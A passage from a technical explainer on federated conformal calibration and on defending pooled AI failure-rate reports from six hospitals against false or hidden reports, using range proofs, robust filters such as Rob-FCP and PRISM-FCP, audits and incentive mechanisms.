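where δ controls how detailed the summaries are. For a target of 90%, δ = 25 guarantees only 77% and δ = 250 guarantees 88.7%. On the CIFAR-10 images, δ = 250 gave 90.2% to 90.6% in the four groups, compared with 85.6% to 93.6% under a joint threshold. On microscope images of nine tissue types, it gave 89.8% to 91.3% in five groups. With δ = 25, one of those groups fell to 85.3%.

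Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, and some would contain only one or two patients. The coordinator sees each participant's count for every combination, along with approximate scores. Wen and colleagues state that the method offers no formal privacy guarantee and assumes a trustworthy server. The coverage guarantee applies only to the mixture of participants, so children at one hospital could still have poor coverage if children elsewhere have better coverage.

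*FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) limits the gap in coverage between groups instead of setting a minimum for each. Participants choose the largest gap they will accept, $c$, for an outcome that matters, such as a correct referral. The coordinator then looks for the lowest threshold that provably keeps the gap within $c$, without going below the ordinary joint threshold, and the sets get larger as a result.

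The proof requires at least $2K/c$ cases for every combination of group and outcome, totaled across participants. For six participants and a limit of 5 percentage points, that is 240 cases. With fewer cases, the only solution is to include the outcome in every patient's set, which satisfies the limit but is useless. Twelve serious failures would meet the requirement only for a limit of 100 percentage points, even if all 12 occurred in one group.

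Ideally, coverage would be right for every individual patient, but no method can guarantee that from limited data without further assumptions. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to approximate it by training a model that translates each site's data into a common, simple distribution, constructing the intervals there, and translating them back. The paper tests the method on intensive-care data and records from two collaborating hospitals, among other datasets, and reports overall coverage close to 90% with fairly short intervals. But the hospitals with 93% and 63% coverage together also had good overall coverage, so this result can't show whether coverage was right for individual patients. The method's guarantee also assumes that the translation is exact.

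### Joint, local or partly pooled calibration

A hospital can avoid all of these assumptions by setting its threshold from its own cases, but the coverage it actually gets will then vary by chance. With a target coverage of $1-\alpha$ and $n$ local cases, the standard deviation of the actual coverage is about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. For a 90% target, that is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and slightly under 1 point with 1,000.

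A joint threshold from a large pool has almost no chance error, but at a particular hospital it may be off by a fixed amount, $b$. The local threshold is better on average once its standard deviation is smaller than $b$, which happens when

$$n > \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{b^2}$$

| Error of the joint threshold at this hospital | Local cases needed to do as well |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 900 |
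| 3 points | 100 |
| 5 points | 36 |
| 10 points | 9 |

The hospital whose coverage was 63% would do better with its own threshold once it has nine cases, the minimum needed for 90% coverage. A hospital that differs from the pool by 1 point should keep the joint threshold until it has about 900 cases.

For an alarm, only positive cases count toward these numbers. A hospital would need about 5,600 encounters to collect 100 cases at MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, or about 1,600 at OHSU's 6.4%. None of the six institutions in the example has more than 6 serious failures, so none could set a 90% threshold for those failures alone.

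This rule depends on $b$, which a hospital doesn't know. With 100 local cases, its measured coverage has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it can't tell a real gap of 3 points from chance. That would take almost 400 cases, roughly four times as many as it takes for local calibration to be the better choice.

Partial pooling avoids an all-or-nothing decision by combining the local and joint estimates, as the beta-binomial model does for failure rates. Take the top bucket in the drug-order example, where the joint error rate was 30%, and suppose that the hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The joint value then counts as much as 83 local cases would. If a hospital has 20 orders in that bucket and 10 contain an error, its estimate is

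$$\frac{10 + 0.30 \times 83}{20 + 83} \approx 34\%$$

The hospital's own 50% rate hardly counts yet. With 83 orders, the local and joint rates would count equally, and with 750, the local rate would get 90% of the weight. If the hospitals' rates varied by 15 points instead of 5, the joint rate would count only as much as about 8 local orders. Six institutions give at best a rough estimate of that variation, so the coordinator should try several plausible values and check whether any hospital's alarm threshold changes.

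Hospitals can also calibrate with less data by adjusting fewer numbers. Temperature scaling changes a single number that makes all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme. With a few hundred cases, a hospital can often estimate one number better than it can fill 27 buckets. Lu and colleagues had each participant fit its own temperature, then used the plain average for everyone before setting the conformal threshold for their jointly trained models. *FedCal* (2024) uses corrections specific to each participant and is designed to improve both local and global calibration. In its analysis, limiting how much the mix of outcomes varies between participants doesn't remove the global calibration error.

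A hospital that adopts a joint threshold should still test it on some of its own cases. If coverage is 90%, the hospital can expect the set to miss the truth in 5 of 50 cases, and there is only about a 2.5% chance of 10 or more misses. If coverage is 63%, that chance is over 99%. Fifty cases are far too few to detect a gap of 2 or 3 points, but they would be enough for the second hospital to notice its shortfall.

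## What one false report can do, and statistical defences

The methods so far don't check whether reports are true. A joint rate based on 12 failures is easy to distort, even unintentionally. A dishonest participant is one that sends false results, whether deliberately or through neglect. Technical papers call such a participant "Byzantine" or a "malicious client".

### Four kinds of false report

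Careless reviewers overlook failures or raise false alarms. An institution that fears a lawsuit may hide failures it has found. A saboteur, such as a hacker or an employee with a stake in a rival supplier, wants the joint result to be wrong. An understaffed institution may make up numbers for cases nobody reviewed.

The table shows what each of them could do to the six institutions' joint rate per 10,000 cases.

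| Kind | What happens | Published rate | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless review | F's reviewers overlook 3 real failures | 6 | 7.5 |
| Careless review | D's reviewers mark 1 correct output in 200 as a failure | 21 | 6 |
| Hiding | D leaves out its 3 failures | 4.5 | 6 |
| Hiding | E leaves out its 6 failures | 3 | 6 |
| Made-up data | D reviews nothing and reports 3 failures in 6,000 cases | 6 | 6.4 |
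| Made-up data | F claims 50,000 clean cases instead of 5,000 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Sabotage | F reports 12 failures instead of none | 12 | 6 |
| Sabotage | F reports 5,000 failures instead of none | 2,506 (25%) | 6 |

F's report passes the basic check that failures do not exceed cases, but a coordinator who sees a failure rate of 25% will know that something is wrong. A false report of twelve failures would be harder to detect. It would still double the joint rate, and F's own rate would be 24 per 10,000, less than half of E's.

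The number of cases needs as much protection as the number of failures. An institution that hides failures can remove only its own from the joint count, but it can invent any number of clean cases. F could bring the joint rate down to 1 per 10,000 by claiming 105,000 cases. The result would also look more reliable than the true one, because the confidence interval narrows as the number of cases grows. With 50,000 cases from F, the interval runs from 1.0 to 3.2 per 10,000, while the honest interval runs from 3.1 to 10.5. An extra zero typed by accident has the same effect.

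The sample size is also easier to protect, because the protocol can fix it in advance for each institution and the supplier's logs record how many outputs the system produced at each site. But the right number of cases doesn't prove that anyone reviewed them. Suppose D reviews none of its cases and uses last year's joint rate to make up a plausible "3 in 6,000". The pooled estimate hardly moves, but the real evidence is only 9 failures in 14,000 cases, so the interval should be 2.9 to 12.2 per 10,000. D's made-up count would also partly hide changes in the system. If an update doubled the failure rate everywhere and D kept sending 3, the pooled estimate would average 10.5 per 10,000 instead of 12.

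### Proving that a hidden number is in range

Secure aggregation makes a false report harder to notice, because the coordinator no longer sees F's row. A range proof restores a minimal check by showing that a hidden number lies between agreed limits.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, designed such a proof for participants who split their numbers between two or more servers. Suppose the limit is 15 failures. E writes its 6 as four binary digits, 0110, and splits each digit into random-looking pieces, one for each server. The servers can check that the digits add up to E's number (4 + 2 = 6) because sums work on the pieces. They also have to check that each digit $b$ really is 0 or 1, since E could otherwise hide a 600 in one of them. That is the case if

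$$b\,(b-1) = 0$$

The arithmetic has to use a prime modulus. With a modulus of 100, a "digit" of 25 would pass, because 25 × 24 = 600, a multiple of 100.

Multiplying is harder than adding, because no server knows $b$. In Prio, the participant does the multiplications itself. It chooses one polynomial, $f$, that passes through the first factor of every multiplication and another, $g$, that passes through the second factors. It sends the servers pieces of the product, $h = f \cdot g$. The servers test whether $f(r)\,g(r) = h(r)$ at a random point $r$. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so a participant that cheated in any multiplication almost always fails the test. The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per participant.

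The proof takes very little computing time. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, a participant needed 26 milliseconds and the servers needed less than 2 milliseconds per participant. Privacy holds as long as one server is honest, but the total is correct only if all of them are.

#### Newer systems

Later designs work with a single server or identify the cheater. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), one server adds up encrypted inputs, and dishonest participants can affect the total only by misreporting within the allowed range. The server discards inputs with invalid proofs and continues. The protocol takes three rounds of messages, while ACORN-robust, the closest earlier system, typically needs 9 to 13 for 500 to 2,000 participants. For inputs of about 1,000 numbers, an Armadillo participant spends about one second on proofs and sends 166 kilobytes, and each additional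 participant adds about 3 milliseconds to the server's computation.

Armadillo suits phones better than hospitals. Ma and colleagues test it assuming that at most 5% of participants are dishonest, a limit that one dishonest hospital in six would exceed, and they use a committee of 512 participants to help decrypt the total. They reject an older system, EIFFeL, because each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants. That growth makes EIFFeL impractical for thousands of phones but would hardly matter for six hospitals.

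A failed proof doesn't show who cheated, since a dishonest server could falsely claim that E's input was invalid to keep E out of the total. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) solves this with signatures. Each participant signs what it sends to each of two servers, and both servers sign a list of the participants they have heard from. If a check fails, the servers compare the signed messages. Two validly signed messages that contradict each other prove that the participant cheated. If a server can't produce the signed message, or its complaint turns out to be false, then the server cheated. The others can then restart without the cheater.

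With 10 participants who each sent 65,536 numbers, TAPAS took 0.2 seconds per participant, 0.56 seconds on the main server and 0.015 seconds on the second server. These timings are for a version designed to resist quantum computers. Its proofs guarantee the limit on each report only approximately, which may be acceptable for model updates. But if the limit is 15 failures, participants need the other version, which enforces it exactly.

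#### What a range proof misses

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of cars that report their speed. If the limits are 0 and 200 km/h, the servers will reject a report of 100,000, but a car doing 150 can still report 90. Limits work less well for failure counts, because the most tempting lie is zero, which has to be allowed. A range proof would therefore stop F from claiming 50,000 cases, but it wouldn't stop D from leaving out its 3 failures.

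Tighter limits reduce the damage from sabotage but can exclude honest institutions. If each institution could report at most 10 failures, F could raise the joint rate to at most 11 per 10,000. A maximum rate of 50 per 10,000 would cause the servers to reject E's report, which may be the most important one in the pool.

### Medians and trimmed means

A different approach is to allow false reports but limit their influence by using a median or a trimmed mean. The median of the six institutions' rates is 4.5 per 10,000. The trimmed mean, which averages the rates left after dropping the highest and lowest, is 3.5. The next table shows how the lies described above change each figure.

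| Report | Rate over all cases | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| D hides 3 failures | 4.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| F claims 50,000 clean cases | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| F reports 12 failures | 12 | 5 | 9.5 |
| F reports 5,000 failures | 2,506 | 5 | 18.5 |

The median works well against sabotage and inflated case numbers. The trimmed mean works less well against sabotage, because F's false rate is trimmed as the highest value, which leaves E's 60 in the average. Neither helps when an institution hides failures. When D leaves out its failures, the joint rate falls by a quarter, but the median falls by more than half because D moves from the middle of the list to the bottom.

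Medians also work badly when failures are rare. If many institutions each reviewed 1,000 cases and the true rate was 6 per 10,000, about 55% of them would find no failures, so the median would be zero.

The more serious objection is that the median would be the same whether E's rate was 6, 60 or 600 per 10,000. This helps if E's number is false. But E may be the one honest institution with a real problem, or the only one whose reviewers look properly. In either case, the median discards the best evidence in the pool. Robust summaries depend on the majority being right. The coordinator can still treat the gap between the joint rate and the median as a sign that somebody should check E's records.

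Researchers developed most of these rules for model training, where each participant sends thousands of numbers or more and the honest participants broadly agree. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them: the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Krum picks the one participant whose numbers are closest to those of its neighbors. With six failure rates and one suspected liar, Krum would pick B, and the published rate would be 4 per 10,000, which is based on a single failure.

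### Filtering by score histograms

A participant's scores contain more information than its failure count, so there is more to compare. The most developed defence that compares scores protects the joint threshold in conformal prediction, which determines the answers on each patient's list.

The threshold needs protection because a lie can push it either way. High scores mean that the model did badly, so a liar who reports only zeros makes the model look better and the lists too short. If liars supply a share $m$ of all scores and the target coverage is $1-\alpha$, the true coverage for everyone else becomes

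$$\frac{1-\alpha-m}{1-m}$$

F has a quarter of the six institutions' cases. If it reported only zeros, coverage would fall from 90% to 86.7%. If it reported only the highest possible score, more than 10% of all scores would be at the maximum, so the threshold would rise to the maximum and every list would contain every possible diagnosis. A, B or D alone could do the same.

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, propose a filter called Rob-FCP:

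1. Each participant divides the range of scores into $H$ bins and sends the share of its scores in each bin.
2. The coordinator calculates the distance between every two of these histograms, normally by squaring the differences between bins, adding them up and taking the square root.
3. For each participant, the coordinator averages the distances to its nearest neighbors. If it expects $K_b$ honest participants, it uses the $K_b - 1$ nearest.
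4. The coordinator keeps the $K_b$ participants with the smallest averages and sets the threshold from their histograms alone.

The filter removes a false histogram that is far from the others, and one close enough to pass can't move the threshold much.

However, the filter can't tell a false histogram from an unusual one. In this invented example, E's patients are harder to diagnose, and F falsely reports that the model never does badly.

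| Participant | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| E (honest) | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| F (false) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

E and F are both 0.37 away from their four nearest neighbors. If F changes its false report to a less extreme 90%, 8% and 2%, its distance falls to 0.25, and a coordinator who expects one liar will exclude E and keep F.

The same rule works even worse on failure rates. E's average distance from its four nearest neighbors would be 56.5 per 10,000, and no other institution's would exceed 3.5. The filter would remove E, and the joint rate would fall to 3.2. If D hid its failures, its rate would be zero, the same as C and F reported, so the filter would keep it.

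#### The coverage bound

Kang and colleagues prove how far coverage can fall despite the filter. With probability $1-\beta$, it is at least

$$1-\alpha \;-\; P \;-\; \frac{N_m\,\sigma}{n_b(1-\tau)} \;-\; \frac{\eta\, n_b+1}{n_b+K_b}, \qquad P = \frac{H z}{2\sqrt{n_b}}\left(1+\frac{2N_m}{n_b(1-\tau)}\right)$$

Here $N_m$ is the liars' total number of cases, $n_b$ is the smallest caseload at any honest participant, and $\tau$ is the number of liars divided by the number of honest participants. The term $\sigma$ is the largest difference between any two honest participants' true histograms, summed over all bins. The term $\eta$ is the rounding error from binning, and $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution that grows slowly with $H$ and $K_b$.

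The term $P$ accounts for chance variation. An honest histogram based on few cases can look unusual, and a false report that deviates by a similar amount can go undetected. For the six institutions, with F dishonest, ten bins and $\beta$ = 5%, $P$ is about 7, or 700 percentage points, so the bound provides no guarantee. If all six had equal caseloads, each would need about 1.3 million cases to bring $P$ down to 5 percentage points.

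The term with $\sigma$ accounts for real differences between honest participants. With one liar among six and equal caseloads, it equals $1.25\,\sigma$, so even a modest difference of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed coverage by 12.5 points. Kang and colleagues point out that larger honest caseloads shrink this term, but that works only if the liars' caseloads don't also grow.

#### Experiments

In practice, the filter did far better than the bound suggests. Kang and colleagues tested it on five datasets, including images of tissue samples and recordings of brain activity during sleep. They set a coverage target of 90% and had 40% of the participants lie.

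| Liars' method | Coverage without a filter | Coverage with Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|
| Shift scores to shorten the lists | 80.5–83.7% | 89.7–90.3% |
| Shift scores to lengthen the lists | 100% | 89.2–90.4% |
| Add random noise to their scores | 93.7–100% | 90.0–92.8% |

The formula above predicts 83.3% for the first case, close to the reported result. In the second case, every list contained every possible answer, so the lists were useless. Even 10% liars, rather than 40%, caused serious damage, as the lists for a dataset with 200 kinds of image grew from about 42 entries to 147.

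The coordinator has to know or estimate how many participants are lying. A guess that is too low keeps some liars' reports, and one that is too high excludes honest participants. In one test, coverage was 90.8% when the coordinator assumed 25% liars, 86.8% when it assumed 5% and 88.0% when it assumed 45%. (The paper gives the true share as both 25% and 40%, and the results fit 25%.) Kang and colleagues propose estimating the number by finding the split at which the retained histograms fit a normal distribution well and the excluded ones fit it badly, but five or six histograms are too few to estimate such a distribution over ten bins.

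Coverage also depends on the number of bins. When 40% of participants added noise, coverage stayed between 88.8% and 90.7% with 10 to 1,000 bins. It dropped to 71.8% with two bins, which are too coarse for setting a threshold, and to 80.3% with 10,000 bins, where chance differences dominate.

Liars can also copy an honest participant's histogram. Even without a filter, this left coverage between 88.3% and 91.4%, and Kang and colleagues conclude that copying does little harm. That is true on average, but an institution that wants to hide its own problem would do this. If E sent A's histogram, the joint threshold would hardly change, and nobody would learn that the model works badly for E's patients.

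#### What the filter assumes

Rob-FCP requires more honest participants than liars, so with six institutions it can handle at most two liars. If three hospitals belong to one group and use the same faulty script, their histograms will agree, and the filter may treat the other three as the outliers.

The filter also requires honest participants to be similar. Kang and colleagues varied how much the mix of answers differed between participants, and coverage stayed between 88.7% and 91.3%. These figures are averages over everyone, so they can't show whether the filter excluded honest participants with unusual cases, or how well the threshold worked for them.

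Finally, the coordinator has to know each participant's true number of cases. Kang and colleagues consider this realistic because the coordinator learns the numbers while the participants train the model together. But hospitals that test a model they bought have no training phase. A histogram contains only percentages, so F could send an ordinary one, claim 50,000 cases and get ten times the influence it should have.

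### A 2026 version that also protects training

Rob-FCP assumes that nobody interfered with the model's training. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) drops this assumption. In its method, PRISM-FCP, each participant sends only a random selection of the model's parameters in each training round. If a malicious participant sends 15 of 50 parameters and adds random noise to damage the model, only 30% of the noise's energy reaches the model on average. Sending fewer parameters also slows training, so the method helps only when the reduction in damage outweighs the delay.

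To set the threshold, PRISM-FCP compares histograms much as Rob-FCP does, but it adds up each participant's distances to the farthest participants instead of the nearest. An honest participant's total then includes its distances from the liars, so liars stand out only if honest participants clearly outnumber them.

Lari and colleagues simulated 100 participants, 20 of them dishonest, with a target coverage of 90%. Without a filter, coverage fell to 87.5% when liars reported zeros. It rose to 100% when they reported very high scores, with prediction intervals more than four times as wide as PRISM-FCP's. With either filter, coverage was about 90%, and PRISM-FCP's intervals were about 14% narrower than Rob-FCP's. (The two papers use the terms "coverage attack" and "efficiency attack" in opposite senses.)

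PRISM-FCP found all 20 liars when the coordinator knew how many there were. When the coordinator didn't know, it flagged histograms unusually far from the median histogram, which also caught all 20, along with about one honest participant. Subtler lies were harder to catch, such as when liars added random noise to their scores on data about superconducting materials. There, the filter missed about 5 of the 20 with 25 bins and excluded as many honest participants in their place. With 100 bins, it missed fewer than one on average. Lari and colleagues warn that liars who add less noise are even harder to detect.

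Partial sharing does not help hospitals that only test a finished model, since they send no parameters. Only the filter would help them. The proof that it removes every dishonest participant and no honest ones relies on a stronger assumption than Rob-FCP's, that all honest participants' errors would follow the same distribution if the model were ideal. The filter still worked in Lari and colleagues' simulations, where participants differed from one another.

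### Hiding inputs and checking them

Both filters read every participant's histogram, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide. Fan and colleagues explain that encryption alone doesn't resolve this conflict. The fast kind of encryption that allows calculations on hidden data supports only addition, but a median requires comparisons and a distance requires multiplication. Encryption that supports any calculation exists, but the fast kind is often at least 85 times more efficient. Most secure systems therefore use range checks instead.

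Fan and colleagues' own system, ByzSFL, moves the calculation to the participants. It uses a rule called FLTrust, in which the coordinator has a small dataset it trusts and calculates a reference from it. Each participant's weight is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{v \cdot r}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}\right)$$

where $v$ is the participant's list of numbers and $r$ is the reference. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 or less if they have nothing in common. Each participant works out its own weight and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it calculated the weight correctly from its encrypted numbers without revealing them. Fan and colleagues report a speed about 100 times that of existing robust methods on encrypted data.

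The proof guarantees that the calculation is correct, but the rule can still be unsuited to the purpose. If a coordinator applied it to the histograms above, with A's as the reference, F's false histogram would get a weight of 0.95 and E's honest one 0.86. Model updates can point in opposite directions, so the rule can give harmful ones a weight of zero. But histograms contain no negative numbers, so even a very misleading one usually keeps most of its weight.

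For six hospitals, a secure enclave is probably simpler. Each hospital sends in its histogram encrypted, and a program inside the enclave compares the histograms as Rob-FCP does and releases only the threshold and the number of excluded participants. The program could also notify E privately that it was excluded, so that E can object. But everyone has to trust the chip and the cloud operator.

Larger pools can reveal group totals instead. Sixty institutions could form ten random groups of six, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the ten group rates. One false report would then distort only one group's rate, and nobody would see any single institution's count. Six institutions are too few for this, because three groups would have only two members each, and either member could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's.

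Participants could also add noise to their histograms and send them openly. Lari and colleagues point out that binning alone gives no formal privacy guarantee, and that adding noise would force a trade-off between privacy, accuracy and protection against liars.

### Why local noise gives a liar more room

The trade-off is worst when every record gets its own noise. Randomized response at ε = 1 reverses 27% of the results, so the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Each "failure" message then adds 1.58 to the estimated number of failures, and each "no failure" message subtracts 0.58. For honest participants, these amounts average 1 for a real failure and 0 for a correct output.

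A dishonest institution can skip the random step. If F always sends "no failure" for 21 of its 5,000 cases, it lowers the estimate by about 12, which on average cancels every failure in the pool. If institutions reported exact counts, F could have hidden only its own failures, and it had none. No one can detect this, because most of F's honest messages would also have been "no failure".

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe randomized response as robust because one phone can change the sum of the noisy answers by at most 1. But correcting the sum for the noise multiplies that change. In their example, each phone flips its answer with probability 49%, so the correction divides by 0.02, and one phone can shift the corrected estimate by 50.

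*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that this weakness is general. Local noise makes each message almost independent of the underlying data, so a large change in the data changes the messages only slightly, and a few false messages can look like a large change in the data. As privacy gets stronger or the number of possible answers grows, the fraction of dishonest participants needed to prevent the others from learning anything useful shrinks toward zero. The paper therefore favors cryptographic methods that produce the result a trusted party would have calculated.

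Adding noise to each institution's total is less dangerous, but it still weakens range proofs. At ε = 1, an honest count of zero will arrive as −4 or lower about once in 110 reports, so the range has to include some negative numbers. D could then hide its own 3 failures and send −4, which would cancel four of the others' failures and lower the joint rate to 2.5 per 10,000. If several servers generate the noise together and add it only to the joint total, participants send exact counts, and a range proof can reject anything below zero.

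## Auditing reports and rewarding honest ones

If F found three failures and reported none, neither a range proof nor a filter such as Rob-FCP would detect the lie. Somebody has to look at F's cases to find the missing failures.

### Re-reviewing a sample

Suppose an auditor re-reviews a random 500 of F's 5,000 cases. Each hidden failure then has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the auditor checks a share $a$ of the cases and the institution hid $k$ failures, the chance of finding at least one is about

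$$1-(1-a)^k = 1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

To reach 95%, the auditor would have to re-review about 3,160 cases, which is most of the original work. Finding nothing in 500 cases is weak reassurance because, by the rule of three, F could still have missed or hidden up to 60 failures per 10,000 cases.

Auditors can find more hidden failures by sampling cases where failures are likely. Suppose two thirds of serious failures are among the fifth of cases that the system scores as riskiest. If the auditor takes all 500 cases from that fifth, each hidden failure has a one in three chance of turning up, and the chance of finding at least one rises to 70%. Auditors can also sample cases that led to a complaint or in which a pharmacist changed the dose. But a hospital that knows the selection rule can report the failures in those cases and hide the rest, so part of the sample should stay random.

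A missed failure doesn't prove that anyone hid it, because F's reviewers may have overlooked it. An internal incident report about the same case would show that staff knew about the failure.

An auditor can learn a lot by comparing a count with the raw records behind it, without having to redo anyone's judgments. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited falling numbers of near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe after it fired most of its air traffic controllers in 1981. An advocacy group obtained the original field reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many were missing from the database. Inspectors hadn't investigated some of the missing reports, and others had never reached headquarters. The FAA later raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589, which changed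 the increase between the two years from less than 5% to 24%.

### Planted cases

The auditor can also put cases with known errors into the queue that F's reviewers work through. The auditor should add these cases only after treatment is over, so that no patient can receive a planted dose. If the auditor plants 20 errors and a site reports each with a probability of one half, the site will report all 20 only about once in a million times.

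Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, since reviewers who catch 90% of errors would find all 20 only 12% of the time. If the pass mark were 15, those reviewers would pass 99% of the time, and a site that reports half the errors would pass only 2% of the time.

Planted cases test every step from the reviewer's screen to the final report, so they catch both a site that reviews nothing and a manager who deletes every failure. But a site that recognizes the planted cases can still cheat. If the planted patients have no earlier visits, F's staff could report all 20 and still hide the 3 real failures. Altered copies of real cases are harder to spot, especially if the supplier's software inserts them without telling anyone at the hospital. The coordinator also has to subtract the planted errors from the joint total.

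### Supplier logs and commitments

The coordinator can use the supplier's log to detect inflated case numbers and to draw the cases for review, so that F can't choose easy ones. But the supplier benefits from a low failure rate and could omit outputs from the log, so hospitals should compare it with their own records.

The review software can record the time of each verdict to show whether anyone read the outputs. A reviewer who entered 5,000 verdicts in four hours would have spent about three seconds on each case.

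A commitment prevents participants from changing their answers later. Before the analysis, F lists its verdict on every case, computes a hash of the list and sends the coordinator only the hash. The coordinator then draws the audit sample, and F must produce a list that matches the hash. So F can't restore a failure it left out once it learns that the auditor has chosen that case, or adjust its count after seeing the joint rate.

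The list should include a long random number that F keeps secret until the audit. If F committed only to "0 failures in 5,000 cases", the coordinator could hash every plausible count and see which one matched. F can also hash each verdict separately and combine the hashes in a tree, which lets it reveal the sampled verdicts without revealing the others.

| Check | What it detects | How a participant could meet it in form only |
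|---|---|---|
| Random re-review | Missed or hidden failures, if there are many | Hide only a few |
| Targeted re-review | Failures that left a warning sign | Report the obvious failures and hide the others |
| Planted cases | Careless review and blanket suppression | Recognize the planted cases and report only those |
| Supplier's log | False case numbers and hand-picked cases | Mark every case "no failure" without reading it |
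| Commitment by hash | Changes after the deadline | Commit to a false list |

### Who should pay the auditor

An audit can become a formality if the auditor depends on the institution for work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

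The researchers then tested a different system in a randomized trial. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs, 233 of 473 plants received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their emissions. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show which mattered most, but a coordinator could copy the whole arrangement by hiring the auditors and paying them from a common fund.

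Audits also have to continue, because their effect on reporting can fade once they end. US universities must report campus crime to the government, which sometimes audits their figures. Lawrence Journal-World's *KU professor’s research suggests on-campus sex assault vastly underreported* describes a study of 269 large universities, 31 of which had been audited. At the audited universities, reported sexual assaults rose about 44% during the audits and then fell back to roughly the earlier level. Reports of robbery, burglary and aggravated assault didn't change. A specific incident can trigger an audit, so part of the rise may have been real, but a temporary rise in one crime looks more like a change in counting. Even universities that the government fined went back to their old rates, according to University of Kansas' *Professor* (2015), which lists the maximum fine at the time as $35,000.

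Six hospitals could therefore get more from a small random audit every year than from one large audit at the start.

### Why institutions under-report

Many failures probably go unreported without any deceit. Federal inspectors identified harm to hospitalized Medicare patients in October 2018 and checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm, or to staff who said that recording such events wasn't standard practice. According to TechTarget, hospitals missed 49% of the events, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. Hospitals also didn't always pass on the events they did record. In a companion memorandum, HHS OIG found that rules required outside reporting for 15 of 94 recorded events, and hospitals had reported 5 of the 15.

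A hospital that does hide failures may fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Suppose hiding three failures saves F $100,000 in expected legal costs. If an audit has a 27% chance of exposing the omission, the penalty has to exceed about $370,000 to make honesty cheaper. A voluntary pool can hardly impose such a penalty, because hospitals would leave or never join.

An institution may also let the others do the work. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, analyze this free riding with a model in which every participant wants to estimate the same average. Each case costs $c$ to review, and single cases vary around the average with variance $\sigma^2$. A participant that works alone and reviews $n$ cases has a total burden of

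$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + c\,n$$

The first term is the expected squared error and the second is the cost of reviewing. The best choice is $n = \sigma/\sqrt{c}$. If $m$ participants share everything, the best plan is for each to review $\sigma/\sqrt{cm}$ cases.

Suppose this comes to 2,450 cases for an institution working alone, or 1,000 cases for each institution in a group of six. The table expresses the error as the number of reviews that would cost the same amount.

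| Situation | Own reviews | Cases behind the estimate | Error, in reviews | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2,450 | 2,450 | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| All six cooperate | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Five cooperate, one does nothing | 0 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 (for the free rider) |

Cooperation is much better than working alone, but free riding is better still. If everyone reasons this way, the six will together review only 2,450 cases, as many as one would have reviewed alone.

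If results are shared only with participants that submit 1,000 cases, a free rider can invent 1,000 cases, collect the others' data and leave out the invented ones when it calculates the average. Checking that the data look realistic doesn't help much, because a participant can review a few real cases and simulate the rest from them.

Paying contributors has the same weakness. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that a contributor whose expected pay does not depend on the true average does better by fabricating data than by collecting any.

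 A fee per reviewed case would therefore reward hospitals for making cases up.

### Rewarding reports that agree with the others

Chen and colleagues' solution is to give each participant worse data the more its own report differs from everyone else's. With five or more participants, it works as follows:

1. The participant submits its cases, which may be real or invented.
2. The coordinator draws a random sample of the others' cases, as large as the participant's own quota, and hands it over unchanged.
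3. The coordinator adds random noise to the others' remaining cases before handing them over. With $\bar y$ for the average of the participant's cases and $\bar z$ for the average of the sample, the noise has variance $\alpha^2(\bar y - \bar z)^2$.
4. The participant learns how much noise there is and gives the noisy cases less weight in its estimate.

If a participant reviews too few cases or invents them, its report will on average be further from the others' reports, and it will get noisier data in return. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that the work a participant saves by reviewing one case fewer than the quota exactly offsets the accuracy it loses. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by deviating while the others are honest. No participant is worse off than it would be alone, and the total burden is at most twice the lowest possible.

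Honest participants also get noise, because their averages differ by chance. Solving the equations for six equal participants gives noise with an average variance of about 14 times $\sigma^2$ and a total burden of about 1.6 times the optimum. Simple pooling with free riding would have a burden of only about 1.4 times the optimum, so six institutions would be better off without the mechanism. With 100 participants, the burden would be about five times the optimum under simple pooling and less than twice the optimum under the mechanism.

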